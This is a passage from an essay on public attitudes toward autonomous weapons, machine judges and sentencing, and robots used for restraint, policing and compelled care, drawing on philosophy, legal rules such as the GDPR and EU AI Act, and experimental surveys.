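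Wording and detail can distort survey answers. Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public*, argue that questions about particular uses of a weapon help show what people think of those uses, but can bias surveys about whether autonomous weapons are permissible at all. They worry about scenarios that stir up moral emotions and language that makes a robot seem human. The term "killer robot" does both of these things. A story about terrorists might make people more favourable to the weapons, though in the four-country experiment, whether the enemy was a terrorist group or a state made no significant difference. Framing can apparently matter even more than performance. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a student newspaper's account of a talk by Horowitz, reports that people were more willing to support the weapons when asked about costs and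 benefits instead of morality, even if they read that the weapons were less effective than human forces.

Polls can't determine how many people must object before their opposition counts as a dictate of public conscience. More than half of Carpenter's respondents opposed the weapons, but only about 41% of those in the Ipsos survey gave the moral reason, and perhaps a third of the people in the drone experiment still objected when the machine was much safer. Dean points out that choosing the threshold is itself a moral question. Someone who thinks conscience must be nearly unanimous will find no dictate in these numbers, but someone who thinks a large, serious minority should be able to stop a new way of killing may find one.

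The dictate could also be conditional. Most people in the drone experiment seemed to want a human to decide unless the machine was less likely to kill civilians by mistake. That is a coherent moral position, and it supports strict limits on any weapon that nobody has shown to be safer, but not a permanent ban. Rosendorf and colleagues warn that the public may turn against such a ban if the weapons become more reliable than humans, though they add that this isn't guaranteed.

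The surveys also leave out many of the people who have most at stake. Despite its title, Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* describes an online survey of just over 1,000 people from 54 countries, whom the organisers did not select to represent those countries. *Beyond Killer Robots* has much better samples but excludes Ukraine and other active war zones. Ukrainians might accept autonomous weapons that hold back an invading army, and they might also know better than anyone what it is like to live under such weapons. The Martens Clause protects people in war, so a measure of public conscience that omits them is incomplete.

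## Judgment and punishment by machine

People argued about machine judges decades before anyone campaigned against autonomous weapons. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer, and he thought the answer was nothing. The question appalled Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* recounts that some people sat at the terminal for hours and others wouldn't let him record what they typed. Weizenbaum came to regard the idea of a computer judge, therapist or teacher as "a monstrous obscenity", and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he applied the phrase to McCarthy's question.

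Weizenbaum also called some uses of computers obscene, and said that merely contemplating them ought to disgust every civilized person. His main example, a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to computers, had nothing to do with courts. But he objected in the same terms to programs that substitute for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love" (quoted in Buchanan, 1976, *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*), and he evidently thought that judging people requires some of these.

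Weizenbaum then admitted that his judgments had "no moral force except on myself" (quoted on the website of the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes). This seems to retract his claim about every civilized person, but perhaps he meant only that he had no authority to tell others what to do. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a letter from that spring, Weizenbaum (1976) denied that people need experts to guide them on moral questions, so he may have expected readers to consult their own consciences and recoil without being told to.

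Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, did not find this reassuring. He pointed out that we don't know what another person considers right, so knowing that he has consulted his conscience doesn't necessarily make us safer. He also thought scientists who abandon research should tell the public why, since citizens and legislators can't otherwise make informed decisions about it.

McCarthy made a similar complaint when he reviewed Weizenbaum's book for Physics Today. Weizenbaum had condemned certain experiments and applications as "obscene", whether or not they were dangerous or would fail. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) asked for a definition of obscenity and how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of avoiding it. He worried that once someone calls a line of research obscene, others start looking for ways to prevent it. He challenged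 Weizenbaum to debate, among other things, whether it would be immoral to build a computer psychiatrist if researchers took the precautions customary in medicine.

The letters are mostly about psychiatrists, with little about judges, but McCarthy's approach is easy to apply to courts. A court would try out a program, look for side effects and adopt it if it did well. Weizenbaum's reply would also apply. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects, whatever happened to their symptoms, and a prisoner sentenced by one might come to see himself the same way.

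### What a computer could not be told

In a passage quoted in Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and may even reach "correct" ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He put no limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but argued that its intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs because it learns about the world differently from a person.

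McCarthy answered that people who can neither hear nor see still develop a view of the world surprisingly like most people's. But like everyone else, they get hungry, fear pain and know that they will die, which weakens the example. Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) still set no limit on how well a program might come to understand human beings, though he called this "just an opinion" and did not think the problem was ready to be worked on.

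Benjamin Kuipers, a younger colleague at MIT, thought the two men were treating a practical matter as a moral one. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), he expected an enormous cultural gulf between any intelligent computer and human beings. He thought a computer would be a bad choice of judge for technical reasons, because judges need to share much of the culture of the people they judge. If he was right, opposition to computer judges should weaken as the gulf narrows. Programs that have learned from vast quantities of human writing are less foreign than anything Kuipers had seen, although a program can read about prison without being afraid of it.

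Weizenbaum sometimes wrote as if the matter depended on the state of technology. In a longer version of the same passage, in Berry (2024), *Judging Computation*, he concludes that since we can't "now" make computers wise, we ought not "now" to give them tasks that demand wisdom. This wording allows that a computer might be wise later, a possibility that "always and necessarily" rules out.

Buchanan reduces the book to a short argument: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems; so it is wrong to make computers deal with problems that require understanding and empathy. He objects that treating people as less than whole persons is sometimes desirable, as when officials count votes without knowing who cast them. Courts do this too. A judge deciding whether a man signed a contract should ignore his charm, debts and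 religion.

Weizenbaum's argument is strongest for sentencing, which is supposed to take into account the whole person and not only the offense. But the argument still needs an explanation of why someone must understand a person in order to punish him. Disgust doesn't provide one, though philosophers of punishment have tried to.

### Blame and the machine that delivers it

In *The Expressive Function of Punishment*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1965) argued that a punishment such as a prison term differs from other unpleasant things a state does to people, such as quarantining them, because it expresses condemnation. It conveys resentment and disapproval, either from the authority that imposes it or from the people "in whose name" the authority acts. Feinberg contrasted punishments with mere penalties, such as getting a parking ticket, being sent off for a foul, or being sacked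 from a job.

The argument against machine punishment runs like this.

1. Punishment is hard treatment that expresses blame.
2. Only someone who can blame can express blame.
3. A machine can't blame anybody.
4. So when a machine sentences a man to prison, he suffers the hard treatment without being punished, and nothing justifies locking him up.

The second step is doubtful. A clerk can read a verdict aloud without blaming the defendant, and a judge who thinks the law is too harsh can apply it without blaming the defendant either. Both pass on someone else's condemnation, which Feinberg's phrase "in whose name" allows for. A machine could presumably do this as well as a clerk can.

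A machine can convey blame, though, only if a person has already blamed the offender. A legislature that makes robbery a crime condemns robbery in general, but it has not considered a particular robber, such as a nineteen-year-old getaway driver who owed money to the man with the gun. Deciding how much he is to blame is part of blaming him. If only software makes that decision, the machine can convey only a general disapproval of robbers. Similarly, an officer who sends an autonomous weapon to find the insurgents in a town has not decided how much any one of them is to blame.

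Antony Duff (2001), in *Punishment, Communication, and Community*, argues that punishment must communicate with the offender, not merely express something about him. Communication needs a person who can understand and respond, whereas someone can express contempt for a person who is asleep. For Duff, a trial calls a citizen to answer a charge before fellow citizens, and punishment is a kind of secular penance, meant to bring the offender to face what he did and make a forceful apology for it. He can also reply that he didn't do it, or that a state that let him go hungry has no standing to condemn him for theft.

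A machine could record all of this and might reduce the sentence in response, but it can't be one of the fellow citizens to whom the offender answers. This counts against a machine that replaces the whole court, but less clearly against one that only calculates the sentence, because the offender owes his apology to his victim and the community, not to the judge.

Anyone who thinks punishment exists only to prevent crime will be unmoved by these objections. For them, a machine that deterred as many robberies as human judges do, but with shorter sentences, would be an improvement, and it would hardly matter whether the machine blamed anyone.

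A camera measures a car's speed, software reads the number plate, and a speeding fine arrives by post. Millions of people have received one and grumbled about the amount. The rule is clear, the driver's character is irrelevant, and on Feinberg's view the fine is closer to a penalty than to a punishment. *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (MacIntosh, 2016) gives parking and income tax as examples of law that machines could enforce, even if most law requires deliberation. A driver who was rushing a dying child to hospital will want to explain this to someone, but the system can let her do so afterwards.

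The arguments from blame apply to prison sentences, but the law has sometimes left judges with little blaming to do. Between 1987 and 2005, federal judges in the United States had to follow a table of 43 offence levels by six categories of criminal history. Each box gave a narrow range of months, and a judge could depart from it only in limited circumstances. If a machine that reads a sentence off the table fails to punish, it is hard to see why a judge who read off the same number succeeded. Perhaps the judge also failed to punish, and many judges at the time disliked the table for that kind of reason. But they still determined the facts that selected the box, looked at the defendant and told him what he had done.

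In 1976, the year of Weizenbaum's book, the Supreme Court struck down North Carolina's mandatory death penalty for first-degree murder. In *Woodson v. North Carolina*, it objected that the law treated convicted people as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass", and it required attention to each person's character and record. A program could consider a great many facts about an individual, perhaps more than a jury would, but it would have more difficulty satisfying *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985). In that case, a prosecutor had told jurors that their decision wasn't final because a higher court would review it. The Supreme Court set aside the death sentence because the jurors might have believed that the responsibility lay elsewhere.

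No program can feel that responsibility. Jurors who receive a program's recommendation might be tempted to leave the responsibility with the program, even though they formally decide. The Court worried partly about outcomes, because jurors who expect someone else to catch their mistakes may be more willing to vote for death. But even if they reached the right verdict, there is something wrong with a procedure in which everyone who helps to kill a man believes that somebody else made the decision. Of the three cases, this is the one where a human author of the punishment seems most necessary. Duff's theory helps least here, because execution ends the offender's chance to repent and be reconciled, whoever orders it.

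### A right to a human decision

Some lawyers and philosophers think that people have a right to a human decision when the stakes are high. John Tasioulas (2022) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that how a decision is made can matter as well as its result. A patient mainly wants a correct diagnosis, but a defendant may also have reason to want judgment by a fellow human being who can take responsibility for it.

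In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) considers whether accuracy, participation, the giving of reasons, individual treatment or harm to third parties could justify a right to have a human decide, and concludes that none of them does so in general. He would usually prefer a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". A risk score is well calibrated if its predictions match actual rates, so that about 30 of every 100 defendants given a 30% chance of reoffending do reoffend.

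People in this dispute tend to mix up four complaints about machine judges: accuracy, explanation, the hearing and answerability. Not all four support a right to a human judge.

If accuracy is the standard, the judge that makes fewer mistakes should decide, whether human or machine. Huq's remedy works well when a program predicts something that later happens or doesn't. It can't settle whether someone deserved a six-year sentence, because no later event shows that it should have been four. Developers could check the program against sentences that human judges have passed, but it would then reproduce the judges' mistakes. Huq accepts that the technical limits of prediction also limit what machines should decide, and judging what someone deserves seems to fall outside those limits.

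Whether a program can explain its decisions depends on what kind of program it is. *Logical Judges Challenge Human Judges on the Strange Case of B.C.-Valjean* (2020), written by a magistrate and a computer scientist, describes software used in trials as opaque because the company that sells it keeps the code secret and because the machine learning inside it would be hard to follow even if the code were public. Older legal software avoided the second problem. In the 1980s Robert Kowalski, Marek Sergot and colleagues turned a large part of the British Nationality Act of 1981 into logical rules that a small computer could run, and a program of that kind can list every rule it used.

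Newer systems can write a fluent judgment, but the reasons in it may not be what produced the result. People, too, sometimes give reasons that did not produce their decisions. Greene retells the case of a patient with disconnected brain halves who gave a false explanation for choosing a shovel, and a judge who dislikes a defendant can find a respectable ground for a long sentence. Juries in England and America normally give no reasons. Published reasons are useful mainly because a higher court can test them and later defendants can rely on them, which they can do whether a person or a machine wrote the reasons.

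In a hearing, what the defendant says must be able to change the decision. A machine could meet this condition. The chatbot ELIZA did not, although it was very good at making people feel heard. Designers could easily build a robot court that asked follow-up questions in a patient voice and then ignored the answers, and the people it sentenced might still be satisfied with their hearing.

The complaint that most clearly calls for a human is that no one answers for a machine's decisions. Weizenbaum raised it in 1972, without mentioning disgust. When no person is responsible for "what the machine says", he wrote, there can be "no question of justice" and finally no basis on which to challenge it. Kuipers insisted that some human is responsible for any act of a machine, at least until we know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. But a minister who answers for a system that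 passes 50,000 sentences a year cannot explain why it gave a particular woman three years. A judge who sentenced her can explain his decision when her lawyer asks, and he may have to meet her again when she applies for release.

Tasioulas's point about a fellow human being is also that the judge lives under the same law and could one day be tried under it. This is a real difference, but it's hard to say how much it matters. Hong Kong's highest court has long included visiting judges from Britain and Australia, who go home afterwards, and it would be strange to say that they wrong the litigants by being foreigners. The litigants need them to listen, decide and put their names to the result. That is a good reason to have a human judge who really decides, but a poor reason for a right to a human who signs whatever the software proposes.

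### What people think of AI judges

Bigman and Gray's participants preferred a human parole committee to a computer. Researchers have since used experiments to study more closely why people object to computers in court.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments in which people rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. They varied whether the judge held a hearing and whether people could understand the decision. Participants rated the AI judge's proceedings as less fair than the human judge's. Both a hearing and an intelligible decision reduced the gap, and in some conditions participants saw the AI judge's proceedings as no less fair.

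The researchers call this "algorithmic offsetting", meaning that a better procedure can make up for the lack of a human. People may still prefer a human judge when all else is equal, and human courts can also hold hearings and explain their decisions. But someone who thought machine judgment inherently degrading probably wouldn't accept it in exchange for a hearing.

Chen and colleagues found that participants preferred the human judge mostly because they expected a more accurate outcome and more thorough consideration. Doubts about whether the parties could voice their opinions, or whether the judge understood their point of view, mattered less. So the public's objection to AI judges appears to depend mainly on outcomes, as its objection to autonomous drones did, unlike the objection Duff or Weizenbaum would make. This interpretation is uncertain, because "thorough consideration" could mean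 either checking the file carefully or taking the defendant seriously.

*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 1,822 participants and a separate meta-analysis covering 3,039. People acknowledged that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court if the judge was human. Trust in the algorithm was especially low when the case was emotionally complex, but not when it was technically complex. This fits the view that people care more about whether a judge understands feelings than about how clever the judge is.

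Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, varied how much of a decision officials handed over to a machine in predictive policing, school admissions and the relocation of refugees. People rated fully automated decisions the least fair. They rated decisions fairest, above purely human ones, when officials used a machine's prediction but stayed closely involved.

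Not every study finds aversion. Araujo, Helberger and colleagues (2020) surveyed 958 people in the Netherlands for *In AI we trust?*, and respondents often rated automated decisions in health, the media and justice as at least as good as those of human experts. They were worried about automated decisions in general, but seemed less worried about particular ones. Germans were similarly more tolerant of a particular autonomous weapon than of autonomous weapons in general.

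None of the people who gave these ratings was awaiting sentence. A defendant with a sympathetic story may want a human judge, while one who expects the judge to dislike his accent may want a machine. The ratings also measure only whether proceedings seem fair. Courts have good reason to care about perceived fairness, because people are more willing to obey a law they think fair. But proceedings can seem fair without being fair, just as users of the early chatbot ELIZA were satisfied with it even though it didn't understand them.

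### The judges we have

Weizenbaum compared computers with a wise judge, but real judges disagree widely with one another. In 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge published a study in which 50 federal judges in the north-eastern United States sentenced the same offenders from the same files. One judge gave an extortionist 20 years in prison and a fine of $65,000, while another gave him three years and no fine.

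In a 1981 survey described in *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, 208 federal judges considered 16 hypothetical cases. All of them agreed to impose a prison term in only three. In one case, the average sentence was 1.1 years and the longest was 15 years.

Some of the variation in sentencing correlates with race. The United States Sentencing Commission (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing*, found that Black men received federal sentences 13.4% longer than white men, after allowing for differences such as the offence and criminal history. Bias may not account for the whole gap, because the Commission's data do not include everything a judge sees.

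A more famous finding, from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), deserves less weight. In 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards, the share of prisoners who won their cases fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, and jumped back after the judges had eaten. But Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of the cases was not random, since prisoners without a lawyer, who usually lose, tended to come last before a break.

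MacIntosh uses this sort of evidence to argue that the rule of law requires automation. The rule of law is meant to ensure that everyone lives under impartial principles, but people are partial, weak-willed and easily tired. Programmers are fallible too, but they can work without hurrying, check one another and invite outsiders to look for bias before anyone's freedom is at stake. He also observes that police and judges already carry out other people's decisions more or less automatically, so letting a machine do it is no great change.

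His case is persuasive where the rules are clear. He admits that on another view of law, the rules are ambiguous and courts have to argue about what they mean, which is harder to automate. Even clear rules, he says, may need a machine that can decide whether to comply, since knowing what law is includes knowing when to break it. A year after Weizenbaum's book, the law professor Anthony D'Amato asked in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977) whether a computer could be programmed to take over the judicial function. He thought the question was a good way to test what theories of law imply about how judges decide.

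In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The judges responded to sympathy, while the model responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to behave more like the judges, but failed.

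MacIntosh would presumably prefer the model, since the judges' feelings about a defendant had no bearing on the legal question. A defender of human judgment might see the same result as evidence of the capacity for mercy that machines supposedly lack. But mercy can't depend on whether we like the defendant, and a capacity that helps sympathetic defendants will usually hurt the rest.

Machines can also be unfair. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) examined COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, in one Florida county. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants. The company replied that a given score predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Mathematicians and economists later proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't be fair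 in both senses at once. Someone has to make the moral choice between them, and a vendor may have done so without telling the court.

A program also repeats its error in every courtroom that uses it, whereas a harsh judge harms only the people who come before her. But people can find the program's error by running it on thousands of files, which nobody can do with a judge. Inconsistency as large as the 1974 study found is also hard to reconcile with respect for defendants. A man who serves 20 years when another judge would have given him three can reasonably doubt that anyone considered what he deserved. Human judges therefore don't automatically provide what critics find missing in machines, and the critics' objection is only as strong as the attention judges actually give to their cases.

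### The law on automated judgments

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation comes closest to a general right to a human decision. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that contain suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

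The GDPR's limits on automated decisions apply only to those based "solely" on automated processing. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. That makes it harder to avoid those limits by having an employee approve the score without scrutiny.

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover most punishment, because the regulation excludes the work of authorities that investigate, prosecute and punish crimes. That work falls under a separate directive, whose Article 11 forbids purely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone, unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. Automated speeding fines are therefore possible, and a legislature could in principle authorise other automated punishments.

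The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies as high-risk any AI system that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, but not software for purely administrative tasks. Several police uses are also high-risk, including programs that assess the reliability of evidence. High-risk systems must allow effective human oversight, and the people overseeing them must be able to disregard the output and be aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. The Act also bans some practices, including using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, which has been prohibited since February 2025.

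The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them just before that date, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For courts and police, the new date is 2 December 2027.

American law leaves more to the judge. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man in Wisconsin challenged his six-year sentence because the judge had consulted a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose workings were a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such scores if they also receive written warnings about the program's limits, but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

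The AI Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". A preamble guides courts in interpreting the law but imposes no duty of its own, and none of the Act's binding articles explicitly requires a person to pass sentence.

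## Restraint, policing and compelled care by machine

Much of the force institutions use doesn't kill or condemn anyone. A nurse holds a confused man's arm while a colleague gives him an injection, a guard blocks a doorway, and a hospital locks a ward at night. Objections about death and blame mostly don't apply when machines do these jobs.

The harm is only partly reversible, however. The police can release a woman whom a robot wrongly detained, but they can't give her back the night she lost, and nobody can take a drug out of a patient once it is in his blood. Restraint also lasts longer than a missile strike, and the person restrained is usually awake and has time to protest, explain and plead, so it matters a great deal whether anybody is there to answer.

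### Nurses and nursing robots

The most detailed experiments on compelled care come from Finland. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023) gave people a short story set in 2035 about Lena, who is an experienced nurse in one version and an advanced robot in another. A patient in compulsory treatment refuses medication. The chief physician has said the patient must have it, but Lena knows it isn't absolutely necessary. Lena either forces the patient to take it or defies the physician and respects the refusal. Each participant read one version and rated ten statements about Lena's actions, for example that they were morally right, necessary or inhumane. The ratings gave a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more approval.

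In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a public library scored the robot's use of force 0.97 points lower than the human's. When Lena respected the refusal, they judged the robot and the human about equally.

Three more experiments tested possible explanations for the gap. People might assume that robot nurses are bad at their jobs, so 981 online participants read that Lena was either highly competent or constantly making mistakes. The robot's use of force still scored 0.58 points lower than the human's when both were competent, and 0.68 lower when both were incompetent. People might also expect a robot's force to end badly, so 267 library visitors learned what happened next. The gap was 0.56 when the patient's condition stayed the same and 0.70 when the patient died of a sudden illness. In the last experiment, with 500 participants, the gap remained whether the physician giving the order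 was a human or an AI. (The paper prints a coefficient of 1.44 for this gap, but the accompanying test statistic implies a difference of about half that.)

The wording of the story may have contributed. The human Lena "decides" to use force, while the robot "calculates" that it is better to do so, which makes the robot sound colder. The University of Helsinki's press release on the research, *Can robots have morals?*, suggests that patients will accept medical AI's decisions as readily as human ones only if the AI has human sensitivity and empathy. That may be true, but the experiments never varied how sensitive or empathetic the robot was.

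An early account of this work, the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019), reported that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey for the sake of a patient's autonomy. The published experiments found this only in special cases. Participants were more lenient towards an incompetent robot that disobeyed than towards an incompetent human who did, and they approved of disobedience most when a robot nurse defied an AI doctor.

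These exceptions make sense if people see disobedience by a human nurse as a breach of her professional duties. She belongs to a chain of command, so they expect her to have good enough judgement to justify disobeying, and they preferred the incompetent human to follow orders. A robot has no such professional standing. When it stops because the patient says no, people may see a safety feature rather than insubordination. Laakasuo and colleagues cite a similar finding about drones, in which people blamed a human pilot more than an AI for cancelling a missile strike against orders. When the doctor is also an AI, the robot doesn't defy any human authority.

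In a separate study, *Ethics 4.0*, participants found it more acceptable for both human and robot carers to respect a patient's refusal than to override it, although they thought a carer who overrode it was more competent and trustworthy. People also judge robots more harshly than humans in some cases that don't involve force. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes research in which people condemned a rescue robot for saving two drunk people who had caused an accident instead of one innocent victim, but accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. The reaction to forced medication may therefore be part of a wider tendency to allow robots fewer morally acceptable choices than humans.

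Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. The story of the robot nurse that forced medicine on a patient mostly provoked aversion and fear. But the residents were reacting mainly to the patient's loss of autonomy, and many became so absorbed in this that they forgot the nurse was a robot.

When they did talk about the robot, they described a cold machine that nobody could negotiate with. A 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could ask the doctor what the order meant. A critical care nurse interviewed for *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* said that nurses question doctors' orders even in intensive care, so they could hardly follow an AI without question. A human nurse therefore checks the order as well as carrying it out. Engineers can build part of this check into a machine. AZoRobotics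 describes a small robot that reminds patients to take their pills and backs off if they refuse something low-risk, such as a painkiller. It weighs the danger of a missed dose against the patient's autonomy, but this is not the same as questioning the order with the doctor.

### Police robots in San Francisco

In 2022 San Francisco argued about robots its police already owned, because a new Californian law required police departments to list their military-style equipment and get approval to use it. On 29 November the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that let the police use robots for deadly force in extreme circumstances. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) said that the department did not plan to give the robots guns, but that a robot might carry an explosive charge to break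 into a building and disorient or incapacitate an armed suspect, if one of three senior officers authorised it. Police in Dallas had set a precedent in 2016, after a gunman killed five officers. Good Authority's *This one chart shows what Americans believe about protests and police responses* recounts that the police killed him with a remote-controlled robot carrying explosives, and that people disagreed about whether this was reasonable.

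The following Monday, dozens of protesters gathered outside City Hall, some with signs that read "We all saw that movie… No Killer Robots". The next day the supervisors banned the use of robots for deadly force and sent the issue back to a committee, so they could still allow it later. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) reports that the vote was unanimous, while SF Bay View's *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now* (2022) reports that it was 8 to 3.

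Officers steered these robots by remote control, and a human would have decided whether to use the explosives. People still objected, even though the policy met the usual demand for human control.

Many of the objections were about the police. In a letter published by the digital rights group EFF, 44 community groups noted that American police had killed 1,054 people in the past year and were three times more likely to kill Black Americans than white Americans. The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* warned that robots let officers "kill impersonally and at a distance". EFF also predicted that police would eventually use emergency equipment in ordinary situations.

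*Regulating Police Robots* (2023) counts officers' safety as an advantage of remote control. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union sees that safety as part of the danger. In *It's Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots* (2022), he argues that police will inevitably overuse force if it carries no risk for them. This objection is serious, but it depends on outcomes and would apply equally to any other weapon that officers could operate from a safe place.

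Some of the reaction did seem to be about robots as such. The community groups' letter also claimed that the public is "naturally uncomfortable with the use of armed robots in any situation", according to The Verge Today's *Killer robot policy san francisco reversed* (2022). In New York, public opposition had already cut short a police trial of an unarmed robot dog. Stanley accepts that science fiction has taught people to find such machines spooky, but he thinks their fear still matters because police sometimes use frightening equipment to intimidate people. He is right that fear is a harm in itself, but a friendlier-looking robot could hurt people just as badly while frightening them less.

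Stanley would also forbid robots to subdue, push, constrain or even nudge people. Police in Oakland, by contrast, dropped a plan to arm robots with shotguns after public opposition but chose pepper spray instead.

Officials on both sides claimed to speak for the public. After the first vote, the police chief said he was humbled by the people's "overwhelming support". A week later, Supervisor Dean Preston said the people had "spoken loud and clear" against killer robots. Neither cited a poll, and a protest can't show which of these objections most residents shared.

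### Power that people cannot contest

The republican tradition in political philosophy offers an objection that fits restraint better. On this view, a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked, even if he never does. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, without having to take account of that person's interests as that person sees them. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defends this idea of freedom against the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who has challenged the role republicans give it in deciding what the state should do. *Digital Domination* (2025) observes that, on the republican view, a person can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them, and that some interference leaves them free.

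Someone who is arrested may still be free in this sense if they can contest the arrest. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes Pettit's suggestion that an act of interference stops being arbitrary if "we can more or less effectively contest the decision". A man held by a machine is dominated if nothing he or anyone else says can make it let go, even if the machine is gentle and was right to hold him.

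Sparrow argues that a superintelligent AI would make humans its pets, however kindly it treated them, because they could never check its power. A guard robot is less alarming because people can switch it off, although the person it is restraining usually can't.

The same theory can also support automation. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) point out that for Pettit only an agent can dominate anyone, and a machine has no will to impose. A police officer who may search people on "reasonable suspicion" has room to follow his own inclinations, whereas a machine would apply the same rule to everybody. Sparks and Jayaram accept that whoever wrote the rule might dominate people through the machine, so they want elected representatives, or people those representatives appoint, to control the system. They also want the system to weigh only factors that everyone can accept, and they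 want people to be able to appeal to a human or another automated system.

The case for replacing an officer's discretion with rules is persuasive when people can learn the rules in advance. But when a program has learned to spot suspicious behaviour from thousands of videos, nobody can state the rule it follows. A man who wants to avoid being detained can't tell what he should do differently. He no longer depends on an officer's mood, but he has lost the predictability that made rules attractive.

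Some republican theorists also think a system can dominate people by giving them a lower status, even if no one in particular dominates them. This complaint would apply to a hospital that used robots to hold down psychiatric patients but nurses for everybody else, even if each robot followed a clear rule.

Sparks and Jayaram admit that anyone who imagines a machine sending them to prison will feel deeply uneasy. They suspect that this is because officials are vulnerable to our blame and resentment, which gives us some influence over how they treat us. An officer who has to face an angry woman while he searches her bag may reconsider. If a machine searched it, she could complain but couldn't sensibly resent the machine. Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure whether this matters enough to require human officials. It seems to matter more in restraint than in most official decisions, because the person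 being restrained is there throughout and the officer can stop at any moment.

### A lock, a car, a guard and a promise

The argument from domination leads to different conclusions about different machines. A lock that shuts the door of a dementia ward at ten every night interferes with the residents' choices, but hardly anyone finds it repugnant. It has no discretion, and a resident who wants to leave can ring for a nurse. If nobody answers, the residents are at the mercy of the hospital's managers, as they would be behind an ordinary bolt.

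A car that won't start when the driver's breath contains too much alcohol is more intrusive, because it tests a particular person and acts on the result. Still, the driver can know the limit in advance and wait or call a taxi. If the sensor is faulty, the driver's only recourse is to blow into it again, which is little help to someone trying to escape a wildfire. An override that records each use would let drivers contest the result on the spot and explain themselves later, though some drunk people would abuse it.

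A guard robot that grips a suspected shoplifter until the police arrive is much more troubling. It has singled her out and is using force on her body, and she can't show it her receipt. A robot that could read receipts would give her one way to contest its decision, and a person watching by camera who could release her within a minute would give her a better one. But the shop decides how quickly that person responds and which excuses count. The robot can't dominate her, because it isn't an agent, but that helps her little when the people who run the shop can.

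Consent given in advance is the hardest case. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has wandered onto a motorway during past manic episodes. While she is well, she has a lock fitted to her front door that shuts her in at night when a wristband detects signs of mania. Pettit holds that a hindrance doesn't count against a person's freedom if it is "subject to the agent's own will". If she can open the door whenever she likes, the lock doesn't make her less free, but it doesn't protect her. If she can't, the lock enforces what she wanted when she was well against what she wants during an episode, and Pettit's condition doesn't determine which is her own will.

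A woman who agrees to let a machine lock her in could settle some of the terms beforehand by limiting how long the door can stay locked and letting her sister open it. The machine has an advantage over a relative with a key, because it will keep to those terms, while the relative might start locking her in whenever it was convenient. But unless someone has planned for a fire, the machine will keep her in a burning house, which she never agreed to.

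### Preferring a machine to a person

People who restrain others, like the relative who misuses the key, have many opportunities to humiliate or hurt them, which is a general reason to prefer machines. A patient whom nurses have mocked while holding him down might prefer a robot, because it wouldn't enjoy restraining him or take revenge for a complaint.

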